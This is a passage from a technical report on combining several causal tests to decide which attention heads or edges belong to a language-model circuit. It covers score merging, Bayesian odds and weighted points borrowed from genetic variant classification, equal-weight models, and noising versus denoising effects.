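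They merged the scores in four ways: the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum and the minimum. The last two correspond to voting rules. Keeping the edges whose maximum score is above a threshold gives the union of the methods' circuits, since one high score is enough to include an edge. Using the minimum instead gives the intersection, since every method must score the edge above the threshold. The minimum is therefore a graded form of the unanimous rule. The mean worked best, but they give no scores for the other three.

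They also tried a different kind of method, edge pruning, which trains a value between 0 and 1 for every edge, starting from one set of gradient scores. The learned values have no sign, so they recovered the signs separately, either from the original gradient scores or from a new gradient calculation. Their hybrid is the plain average of all four methods. The table gives results on the benchmark's private test data, including the CPR for each combination of model and task. Qwen is Qwen-2.5, a small language model.

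| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single gradient method | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three gradient methods did not improve the overall CPR. It raised CPR on IOI in both models but lowered it by as much on multiple-choice questions. Adding edge pruning improved the overall CPR, though edge pruning alone achieved two thirds of the hybrid's gain over the best gradient method. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since Mondorf and colleagues chose edge pruning's settings by searching for the best CPR and CMD on validation data.

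Adding edge pruning as a fourth method helped more than averaging the first three, plausibly because it evaluates many edges at once and can detect some of what the gradient methods miss. The gradient methods all estimate the exact patching effects, so averaging them can at best bring the scores closer to those effects. Mueller and colleagues found that even exact effects don't always produce good circuits. On IOI in Qwen-2.5, circuits built from exact effects had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for those from one of the integrated-gradient methods. They suggest that this may be partly because they ran exact patching, which is slow, on fewer examples, and partly because the effect of ablating one edge is an imperfect guide to the effect of ablating many together.

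The evidence is limited because it covers only three combinations of model and task, and the multiple-choice score comes from only 50 private test questions. The hybrid also came first on the public test data, with an average CPR of 1.76 against 1.55, but Mondorf and colleagues advise caution about that comparison because they couldn't exactly reproduce the baseline scores.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark organisers' report on the competition that Mondorf and colleagues entered, concludes that combining methods may be an "accessible and fruitful" direction for research. It finds no clear winner among the eight methods entered. The hybrid had the strongest CPR scores, while Nikankin and colleagues' entry did especially well on CMD, so the best method seems to depend on the metric. The report does not compare running times,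 which matter because the hybrid requires running all four of its methods.

### What an average hides

A head with an average effect of 0.10 might have that effect on every prompt, or an effect of 1 on a tenth of the prompts and none on the rest. The average also hides changes of sign. Nikankin and colleagues computed edge scores on ten samples of the data and found that scores changed sign between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions.

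They therefore kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its mean score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. On validation data, this raised CPR in all six combinations of model and task they tried, but made CMD worse in four. Their interval is also too narrow. The spread of an edge's score over ten bootstrap samples (random redraws of the data with replacement) already estimates the sampling error, but they divide it by √10, so some edges whose scores have doubtful signs will pass the filter.

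An average over prompts can also make a circuit look better than it is on particular inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the prompts on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. It paired 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and each circuit's, which is 0 when they are identical.

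| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The IOI circuit did worst on an ordinary sentence, "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", for which the model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some components outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. But the other four involved a basketball, so this can't be the whole explanation. Even in its ten worst cases, the greater-than circuit had the same top prediction as the model.

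Some of the divergence comes from the unusually harsh pairing. The average divergence was lower when only the names differed, as in the original IOI experiments, but the worst case for IOI was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

Reporting a high percentile alongside the mean would reveal such failures and doesn't require many prompts. The largest of 59 independent results has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile, because the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%.

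## Bayesian updating from one test to the next

A researcher who has tested a head usually wants to know the probability that it has the causal role. That probability depends on both the test results and the base rate, which is how common causal heads are. Bayes' rule combines the two, whereas votes, combined p-values and average effects leave out the base rate and so don't give the probability. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A base rate of one in six means odds of 1 to 5.

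posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each result

The prior odds are the odds before testing and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. In the standard example a pass multiplies the odds by 8 and a fail multiplies them by 0.22, so for a head with two passes and one fail:

posterior odds = 1/5 × 8 × 8 × 0.222 = 2.84

probability = 2.84 / (1 + 2.84) = 0.74

| Tests passed | Posterior odds | Probability of causal role |
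|---|---|---|
| 3 | 102 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 2.84 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0022 | 0.002 |

The researcher can update after each test, using the posterior odds from one test as the prior odds for the next. The order of the results does not affect the final odds.

### Choosing k from the costs of error

When the tests are equally good and independent, the posterior odds depend only on how many tests the head passes, and they rise with every pass. Any probability threshold is then equivalent to a k-of-n rule, and Bayes' rule is a way to choose k. Accepting heads with a probability above 0.5 requires two passes, and raising the threshold to 0.9 requires three.

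The threshold itself follows from the costs of the two errors. If a head is causal with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false acceptance, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Accepting is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false acceptance / cost of a miss

If a false acceptance is as bad as a miss, accepting a head is worthwhile only when its odds exceed 1. Heads with two passes have odds of 2.84, so accepting them stops being worthwhile once a false acceptance is about 2.8 times as bad as a miss.

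The same formula works for other base rates. If 1% of edges are causal, the prior odds are 1 to 99. Two passes and one fail give a combined likelihood ratio of 14.2, which is "strong" evidence on Jeffreys' scale as reproduced in *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024), but the prior is so low that the edge still has only a 0.13 probability of being causal. With three passes, the probability is 0.84.

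If the tests differ in quality, each result has its own likelihood ratio, so counting passes is not enough. Instead of multiplying the ratios, we can add their logarithms as points.

### Using the measured effect

A likelihood ratio can also use the measurement itself, which avoids treating a narrow fail like a complete one. Suppose each test produces a z-score with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-causal heads and on 2.12 for causal ones. A threshold of 1.28 then gives the sensitivity of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.1 from the standard example. Dividing the two normal densities gives

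likelihood ratio = exp(2.12 × z − 2.25)

A z-score of 3 has a likelihood ratio of about 61, while a z-score of 1.3, which barely passes, has a ratio of 1.7. A score of 1.2 fails but has a ratio of 1.3, so it slightly favours a causal role. A head that scores 1.2 in all three tests has a 0.33 probability of having a causal role, compared with 0.002 if we use only the fact that it failed each test.

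If both kinds of error are equally bad, using the z-scores would lead to about 3.3 wrong verdicts among the 144 heads, compared with 5.9 for the 2-of-3 vote. But the researcher would need to know how scores are distributed in both groups, which is harder to establish than two error rates.

### When to stop and what to test next

Updating after each result can save tests. If wrongly accepting a head is as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the researcher accepts any head with odds above 1. A head that passes its first two tests has odds of 12.8, and failing the third would only lower them to 2.84. A head that fails its first two would be rejected even if it passed the third. The researcher therefore needs the third test only for heads whose first two results disagree, about 29 of the 144. This takes about 317 tests instead of 432 and gives exactly the same verdicts as a 2-of-3 vote.

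A researcher can decide which head to test next by calculating how much each test would reduce uncertainty on average. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The expected fall in entropy is called the expected information gain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits the idea to a 1956 paper by Lindley.

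In the standard example, the uncertainty about an untested head is 0.65 bits of entropy, and one test removes 0.24 bits on average. A second test removes an average of 0.37 bits if the head passed the first test and 0.08 bits if it failed. A researcher who can run only some second tests will therefore learn more on average by retesting the heads that passed.

Tests also differ in how much compute they use. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores an experiment by its expected information divided by the resources it uses, and gives zero to any experiment that exceeds the budget. On that measure, a gradient estimate that provides a quarter as much information as exact patching is the better choice if it uses a tenth as much compute.

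The standard procedure for choosing interventions, as *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it, is to recompute the expected information gain of every candidate after each result and pick the highest. This considers only the next test, and it counts information even when it can't affect a decision. A third test on a head with two passes would still provide an expected 0.11 bits, although it can't change the verdict if both kinds of error are equally bad. Choosing tests only by whether the next result could change the verdict can end testing too early. After one fail, no single pass can raise the odds above 1, but two passes would raise them to 2.84.

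Choosing tests adaptively doesn't always reduce the number needed. Asiaee tried it on a pruned image classifier, favouring interventions on units with large outgoing weights and reweighting the results so that the estimand stayed the same. Certifying that the pruned network matched the original at least 90% of the time took 131 samples when interventions were chosen adaptively and 64 when they were drawn at random. Asiaee found adaptive choice more useful for detecting failures than for certifying a circuit that already works well.

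### The two-groups model

So far the base rate has been stipulated, but a researcher who tests all 144 heads can try to estimate it from the results. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, describes the method for studies that test thousands of genes at once. Each gene is either null, with probability p₀, or non-null. The z-scores of null genes have density f₀ and those of all genes together have density f. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a gene with score z is null is

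fdr(z) = p₀ × f₀(z) / f(z)

Statisticians call this the local false discovery rate. The researcher can estimate f from the histogram of all the scores, without modelling the non-null genes separately.

Efron's main example compares 6,033 genes in 52 men with prostate cancer and 50 healthy men. Seventeen genes had z-scores between 3.1 and 3.3. If 93% of all genes are null and their scores follow a standard normal distribution, about 2.7 null genes should fall in that range. The local false discovery rate there is therefore 2.7 / 17 = 0.16, so each of the 17 genes has about a 0.84 probability of being non-null.

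Efron reports genes with a rate of 0.2 or less, which means posterior odds of at least 4. This threshold treats a false report as four times as bad as a miss. The model implies that about 420 genes were non-null, but only 51 qualified, because most of the non-null genes had scores that null genes often reach too.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the average error rate across the list of accepted cases. Cai (2008), in *Comment*, argues that the local rate is a better basis for large-scale testing than p-values. Efron (2008), in *Rejoinder*, takes up Cai's suggestion to use both rates, selecting the list by the average rate and using the local rate to show how certain each entry is. In the standard example, the 14% error rate among heads with two or more passes combines 1% among heads with three passes and 26% among heads with two.

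Efron also estimates the null distribution from the data. The method assumes that most scores near zero come from null cases and fits a normal curve to the centre of the score histogram. This can change the conclusions. In a study of two kinds of breast cancer, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% level found 107 genes with the standard normal null and none with the fitted null, which was wider. In an HIV study, the fitted null was narrower, and the number of genes found rose from 22 to 180.

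A fitted null seems particularly useful for attention heads because it compares each head with ordinary heads. With many prompts, testing against a null of exactly no effect screens out almost no heads. Efron simulated a similar situation, in which 90% of true effects were scattered closely around 0 and 10% around 2.5, and counted effects of at least 1.5 as interesting. The fitted null gave nearly the correct probability that a case was uninteresting, while the standard normal null was far off.

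Suitable data are easy to collect. When Huang ranked all 144 heads separately on each half of the copying prompts, the two rankings correlated at 0.974, so sampling error would not be the main difficulty.

The small number of heads is a bigger problem. In Efron's simulations with 1,500 cases, an estimated rate of 0.12 was typically off by about a quarter when the null was fitted. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the same estimate from 144 heads would typically be off by a factor of about two. Efron also assumes that at least 90% of cases are null, but only 83% are in the standard example. A larger share of causal heads makes it riskier to treat the centre of the histogram as null. A graph with 32,491 edges suits the method better because it has more cases and a larger share of them are null.

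The model also takes only one score per head, so a researcher with three tests would have to combine their scores first, for instance with Stouffer's method. Estimating the joint distribution of several scores instead takes far more data. Another response, also titled *Comment* (2008), calls the steps in Efron's approach "unattractively ad hoc" and replaces them with a single statistical model. That model gave results similar to Efron's on four of his examples.

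### Priors, dependence and vague hypotheses

Bayesian methods are often criticized because the prior is subjective. The objection has force when test results are mixed, which is when a combination rule is needed. Suppose one researcher gives a head a 5% chance of being causal and another gives it 50%. After three passes, their probabilities are 0.96 and 0.998, so the disagreement hardly matters. After two passes and one fail, they are 0.43 and 0.93, and the two researchers would reach opposite verdicts.

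One option is to publish the likelihood ratio, 14.2 here, and let readers apply their own priors. Another is to start from a base rate estimated across all heads and adjust it only for a stated reason. With Efron's formula for this adjustment, a gene's local false discovery rate of 0.40 under an average prior of 90% null drops to 0.069 if there was good reason beforehand to give the gene an even chance of being null. A head in a layer where earlier work had located the mechanism might deserve a similar adjustment. Using a vote instead of a prior doesn't avoid the problem, because the best k for the vote also depends on the base rate.

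Multiplying the likelihood ratios also assumes that the tests are independent once we know whether the head is causal. If the three tests always agreed, three passes would give no more evidence than one, and the head's probability would be 0.62 instead of 0.99. Bayes' rule still works without independence, but the second likelihood ratio has to compare the shares of causal and non-causal heads that pass the second test after passing the first. If those shares were 0.9 and 0.5, the second pass would multiply the odds by only 1.8. Researchers rarely know these shares.

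Heads may also be correlated. Efron notes in the rejoinder that false discovery rates stay relatively unbiased when cases are correlated, but any one study can still be far off. In a simulation with correlated genes, an average of 9.1% of the discoveries made by the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a 10% level were false, but this rose to 29% in the 5% of runs with the widest histograms and fell to 3% in the 5% with the narrowest. Fitting the null helps because the researcher can see the width of the histogram.

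The hardest objection is that the hypothesis "this head has a causal role" may be too vague to have a likelihood. To say that a test passes causal heads 80% of the time, a researcher must know which heads count as causal. Heads with large effects will pass more often than heads with small ones, so the 80% is an average that depends on the effect size the researcher chooses as a cutoff.

The remedy is to state a claim about a measurable quantity, as Asiaee does by declaring the inputs, the interventions and the score. The claim might be that zero ablation of a head lowers the logit difference by at least 5% on average over IOI prompts. Suppose the true effects across heads follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and one head has an estimated effect of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.04. Weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision gives a posterior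 with mean 0.037 and standard deviation 0.031. The probability that the true effect is at least 0.05 is then about one in three, even though the estimate is above 0.05. Efron describes a similar model without separate groups, in which the researcher estimates the spread of true effects from all the cases. Such a posterior is precise, but it applies only to the declared test and not to other baselines.

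### Posteriors in interpretability research

No published work appears to combine several causal tests into a posterior probability that a head or edge belongs to a circuit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, suggests that Bayesian methods for learning graph structure "could be adapted" to finding circuits. Parekh draws only an analogy between a posterior probability and the share of pruning settings in which an edge survives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) controls the false discovery rate when selecting features. This limits errors in the list of selected features but doesn't give each feature a probability.

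Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) make the closest attempt in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*. They studied a small network that predicts the properties of 350 animals. One layer of 24 units represents which of 36 types of property the network should predict. For each type, they measured accuracy under all of the nearly 17 million possible combinations of ablated units. They gave every combination the same prior probability and computed the distribution over combinations given a correct answer. From this distribution they calculated the probability that each unit was left intact. A probability near 1 means that the network needs the unit, near 0 that the unit interferes, and near 0.5 that it makes little difference.

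This has the form of a posterior, but its values measure how much the network depends on each unit, not the probability of membership. Nam and colleagues found that using accuracy as the likelihood made the distribution too flat, so they weighted each combination by the odds of a correct answer. Suppose ablating one unit always lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50. The odds of a correct answer are 19 with the unit and 1 without it, so the unit gets a value of 19/20, or 0.95. With plain accuracy it would get 0.66. Neither value would approach 1 with more data, as the probability of a true hypothesis should. Nam and colleagues also considered treating each of about a million predictions as a separate trial, but that put all the probability on a few nearly perfect combinations.

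They suggest applying the method to attention heads, but the exact calculation took nearly 100 hours of GPU time for 24 units, and 144 heads have about 10⁴³ combinations. An approximation using a trained sampling network came close to the exact distribution in about 1% of the computing time, but they warn that the network becomes much harder to train as the number of units grows.

Two other methods produce a number between 0 and 1 for each component. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) mixes noise into every component's output and trains weights that control how much of the original signal gets through. The derivation refers to a prior and a posterior of the circuit, but the method just keeps the components with the highest weights. A weight of 0.7 means that 70% of the signal is preserved, not that the component has a 70% chance of belonging to the circuit.

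In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) come nearer to a usable probability. They trained a neural network on small transformers whose circuits are known by construction to estimate whether each edge belongs to the circuit, using an objective that rewards accurate probabilities. On 16 unseen cases the median AUROC was 0.946, which means that a circuit edge scored higher than a non-circuit edge about 95% of the time. But AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it can't show whether edges scored at 0.8 belong to the circuit 80% of the time. The scores also reflect how common circuit edges were in the training cases, which may be quite different in a model such as GPT-2.

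Tan and colleagues also prove that the effect of changing one edge can depend on another edge that feeds the same component, so scoring edges separately can miss what matters. Backup name mover heads pose a similar problem in IOI. The model relies on them more when the main name movers are ablated, and a separate probability for each head can't represent that dependence.

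## Weighted evidence scores

When tests differ in quality, a researcher can replace the count of passes with a weighted score, which gives each result its own number of points and accepts a component if the total is high enough. If the tests are independent, the best points are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule:

score = log₂(prior odds) + sum of log₂(likelihood ratio) over all results

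With base-2 logarithms, each additional point doubles the odds that the component is causal, and a score above 0 means it is more likely causal than not.

Suppose a researcher has three tests of unequal quality for the 144 heads. The prior odds are still 1 to 5, or −2.32 points.

| Test | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Points for a pass | Points for a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | +4.17 | −3.25 |
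| B | 0.7 | 0.2 | +1.81 | −1.42 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | +1.00 | −0.81 |

A head that passes only A scores −2.32 + 4.17 − 1.42 − 0.81 = −0.38, a probability of 0.44. A head that passes B and C but fails A scores −2.76, a probability of 0.13. A majority vote would instead accept the second head and reject the first. The first head scores higher at any base rate, because passing A instead of failing it adds 7.4 points, while passing both B and C instead of failing them adds 5.0.

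If both kinds of error are equally bad, the score accepts the heads that pass A and at least one of the other tests.

| Rule | Causal heads missed (of 24) | Other heads accepted (of 120) | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A alone | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| 2-of-3 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| 3-of-3 | 14.9 | 0.4 | 15.3 |
| Weighted score above 0 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

Here the researcher would do better to discard B and C than to give them equal votes.

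### Where the optimal weights come from

Economists and engineers found these weights separately. Nitzan and Paroush studied groups of experts choosing between two options in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). They proved that the best rule is always a weighted majority. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* gives their weight for an expert who is right with probability p:

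weight = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the special case in which a test is equally accurate on causal and non-causal components. If the options are also equally likely and the errors equally costly, three experts who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time should take a majority vote. The majority is right 90.2% of the time, slightly more often than the best expert. If the third expert is right only 60% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to 87.6%, and the group should follow the best expert instead. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* calls following the best expert the "elitist expert rule".

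*Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (Chair and Varshney, 1986) solves the version with separate false alarm and miss rates, where a centre combines yes-or-no decisions from several sensors. The points for A, B and C in the table come from its rule.

Such a centre loses information if the sensors send only verdicts. *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives an example with four sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Combining their verdicts gives a false alarm rate of 1.4%, while combining the raw measurements gives 0.1% and a slightly higher detection rate. As a compromise, each sensor can send a few bits about its confidence along with its verdict. A causal test could similarly report a strong or weak pass, each worth a different number of points, much as geneticists grade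 evidence.

### How geneticists moved from rules to points

When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene, it has to decide whether the variant is pathogenic (causes disease) or benign (harmless). In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published a guideline with 28 criteria for deciding this. Each criterion had a default strength that laboratories could adjust. If a variant disables a gene whose loss is known to cause the disease, that is very strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic. A reliable laboratory experiment showing damage is strong evidence, absence from healthy controls is moderate evidence, and agreement among computer predictions is supporting evidence.

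A table of rules assigned each variant to one of five classes based on the criteria it met. For example, a variant was classed as pathogenic if it met two strong criteria and as likely pathogenic if it met three moderate ones. It was classed as "of uncertain significance" if the evidence matched no rule or was conflicting. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* reports that the committee defined "likely" as more than 90% certain and called this definition "common, albeit arbitrary".

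In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (2018), Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues asked whether these rules were consistent with Bayes' rule, which the committee had not considered when writing them. They noticed that many pairs of rules differed by replacing one criterion with two from the next weaker level. In Bayesian terms, this makes each level's likelihood ratio the square of the one below. They set the prior probability at 0.10 and the ratio for very strong evidence at 350, which determines the ratios for the other levels. *Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) replaced the ratios with points proportional to their logarithms.

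| Strength | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 |

Evidence that a variant is benign gets negative points. A total of 6 to 9 means likely pathogenic, and 10 or more means pathogenic.

Of the 18 rules, 16 fitted this model. The other two were in the wrong order. Two strong criteria counted as pathogenic with 8 points and a probability of 0.975, while one very strong and one moderate criterion counted as only likely pathogenic with 10 points and a probability of 0.994. A committee of experts had made the same kind of ranking error that a majority vote makes with tests A, B and C.

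Laboratories could also use the points to combine conflicting evidence. A variant with one very strong and two moderate pathogenic criteria and one supporting benign criterion scores 8 + 4 − 1 = 11. It is still classified as pathogenic, with a 0.997 probability of being so. A variant with two strong pathogenic criteria and one strong benign criterion scores 8 − 4 = 4 and is classified as uncertain, with a 0.675 probability of being pathogenic.

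Researchers can also now set the points for a type of evidence by measuring its strength. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* converts a likelihood ratio into points by taking its logarithm to base 2.08, so a pass on test A would be worth 3.9 points, or about one strong criterion. In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) calibrated computer predictions in a similar way. The 2015 guideline had counted these predictions only when several programs agreed, and Pejaver and colleagues found that this unanimity requirement had no quantitative support.

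Switching to points changes few classifications. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points to 6,606 already classified variants, and 299 (4.5%) changed class.

The guideline is still moving to points. Mayo Clinic (2026) teaches in its course slides that laboratories should now prefer points to combinations of criteria. The next version, 4.0, uses a Bayesian points system throughout. Its goals include avoiding double-counting and giving guidance on conflicting evidence (Laner, 2026). In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues had laboratories classify 30 variants under the draft, with an average of 26 classifications each. Agreement exceeded 90% for 28 variants on a three-level scale (pathogenic, uncertain or benign, with the "likely" classes merged in). This measures consistency rather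 than accuracy, and the organisers had given every laboratory the same evidence. ClinGen, the consortium that runs the pilot, was still changing its calculator in July 2026 and labels it as not for clinical use.

### What the points take for granted

Tavtigian and colleagues got the ratio of 350 by searching for values that would reproduce the committee's rules, not by counting how often pathogenic and benign variants meet each criterion. The good fit therefore shows that the rules are nearly consistent with one another, but not that 90% of the variants called likely pathogenic are pathogenic. The model also treats all the criteria as independent.

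The prior is easy to overlook because it is built into the cut-offs. The 2020 paper lists this as a weakness of the points system. With a prior of 0.10, a variant with no evidence either way is 90% likely to be benign, so a single supporting criterion, worth −1 point, is enough to classify it as likely benign. For four variants in the pilot, more than 20% of curators disagreed with the result, and three of these were classified as likely benign on −1 point alone. The curators were probably judging the slight evidence, while most of the confidence in the result came from the prior.

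Interpretability researchers who copied these cut-offs would have the same problem in reverse. A score of 6 points gives a probability of 0.90 when the prior is 0.10, but only 0.45 for a graph in which 1% of edges are causal. The prior has to be explicit in the score, as in the formula above, so that researchers can change it for a different kind of component.

### When equal weights do as well

Optimal weights require known error rates, which are often unavailable even in engineering. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* describes the rates in Chair and Varshney's rule as "not readily available in practice" and estimates them by comparing each sensor's decision with the combined decision. This works only if the combined decision is usually right. If two of three causal tests shared a bad baseline, the method could wrongly rate the third test as the unreliable one.

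Psychologists have long known that badly estimated weights can be worse than none. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared regression, which estimates the best weight for each predictor, with standardising the predictors and adding them up. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the outcome. The regression figures come from cross-validation, which tests the weights on cases not used to estimate them.

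| Outcome | Cases | Predictors | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly outperformed equal weights only where it had 78 cases per predictor. According to Dawes, the two methods perform equally well at about 15 to 20 cases per predictor. With fewer cases, the regression weights partly fit chance patterns in the sample, an error that equal weights avoid.

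Equal weights also lose less accuracy than one might expect, because many different weightings rank cases in nearly the same order. If X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes calls this a flat maximum because predictions hardly get worse as the weights move away from their best values. This holds only if every predictor has the right sign and the predictors are not negatively correlated.

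Dawes also recommends equal weights when nobody can measure the outcome, and interpretability researchers are usually in a similar position. A researcher may not know any test's sensitivity but still be confident that causal heads tend to have larger effects in every test. If the researcher has decided how to count heads that work against the right answer, adding the standardised effects then gives a reasonable ranking, but not a probability or a cut-off.

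Equal votes nevertheless did badly with tests A, B and C, partly because a vote reduces each measurement to a pass or fail, whereas Dawes added up the measurements themselves. Another reason is that the tests differ greatly in quality. The researcher can correct for this without exact weights, knowing only that A is much better than the others. If she gives 2 points for passing A and 1 each for passing B and C, and accepts heads with at least 3 points, she gets the same verdicts as with the optimal score.

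Coarse weights like these seem the best choice for most causal tests at present. If a researcher estimated a sensitivity of 0.8 from 24 known causal heads, the standard error would be about 0.08, so a test that scored 0.75 might well be as good. Treating the two tests as equal does little harm. A test should get extra weight only when there is good evidence of a large difference.

### Vetoes within a score

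Some failures seem too serious for any number of passes to offset. A score can handle them with a large negative weight or a required item, which is a test that a component must pass before its points count.

The 2015 genetics guideline had such a veto. It classified a variant as benign, regardless of other evidence, if more than 5% of the gene copies in a population carried it, since a common variant is unlikely to cause a rare disease. Tavtigian and colleagues left this criterion out of their model because absolute evidence is contrary to Bayesian reasoning, but they thought it useful as a filter before applying the model. Ghosh, Harrison and colleagues (2018) refined the criterion in *Updated Recommendation for the Benign Stand Alone ACMG/AMP Criterion* and identified nine variants as possible exceptions.

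In a Bayesian score, a fail rules out a component only if causal components never fail the test. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.1. A fail then subtracts 6.5 points. Three passes on tests from the standard example add 9 points, so a head that fails the first test and passes the other three still has a 0.53 probability of being causal.

A test can also lose its veto when a researcher adds other tests. With only A, B and C, a head that fails A is always rejected, because passing B and C doesn't make up for the failure. If the researcher adds three more tests like C, a head that fails A and passes the other five scores +0.24 and is accepted, even though nobody decided that A should matter less.

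Whether this is a mistake depends on what A measures. If all six tests look for the same causal role and their errors are independent, accepting the head is right, since a non-causal head would rarely pass five tests by luck. If A tests something the claim specifically asserts, such as necessity, passing A should be required. The researcher can reject fewer causal heads by setting a lenient threshold for A and giving points for how far a head exceeds it.

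A milder safeguard is to cap the points from similar tests. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records a new cap like this for three types of evidence about splicing, the step in which a cell cuts and rejoins a gene's RNA. If the four tests like C could add at most 2 points in total, the head that fails A would score −1.76, and its probability would fall from 0.54 to 0.23.

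## When the tests measure different causal properties

Two accurate tests of the same component can give different results because they measure different effects. Most of the rules so far treat mixed results as a sign that at least one test is wrong, and they reduce that test's influence by outvoting it, averaging it with the others, or discounting it with Bayes' rule. A researcher who mistakes a difference between effects for an error will lose information about what the component does.

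Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, recommend studying a causal question with several approaches whose main biases are unrelated. Agreement between the results then strengthens the conclusion, while disagreement often gives researchers good reason to suspect error and re-examine the biases of each approach. This works because every approach addresses the same question, such as whether an exposure causes a disease. Noising and denoising address different questions, so their results can differ no matter how many prompts the researcher uses.

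### Pure and natural indirect effects

Noising and denoising a head involve four logit differences, one each from the clean, corrupted, noised and denoised runs. The noised run uses the clean prompt but takes the head's output from the corrupted prompt, and the denoised run does the reverse.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe the tests in the terms of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Denoising gives the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising gives the natural indirect effect (NIE):

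PIE = denoised − corrupted

NIE = clean − noised

The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = NIE − PIE = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

Both tests switch the head between the same two values, but the other information that reaches later layers comes from the corrupted prompt in denoising and from the clean prompt in noising. The interaction is how much the head's effect changes when that other information goes from corrupted to clean.

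Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. Suppose components A and B feed a third component, and only the third directly affects the output. In an AND gate, the third component is active only if A and B both have their clean values. In an OR gate, one clean value is enough. The table shows the results of testing A in both gates and in an ADDER gate, where the contributions of A and B are summed.

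| Gate | Clean | Noised | Denoised | Corrupted | NIE | PIE | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the AND gate, A is necessary, but restoring it alone does nothing. In the OR gate, restoring A is enough, but removing it has no effect while B is present. The results for B are the same. The unanimous rule would therefore reject both inputs of both gates, although every measurement is correct.

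A component can also pass denoising because its clean value already includes what earlier components contributed, even though those components fail the test. In a made-up example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the model's initial representations of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron.

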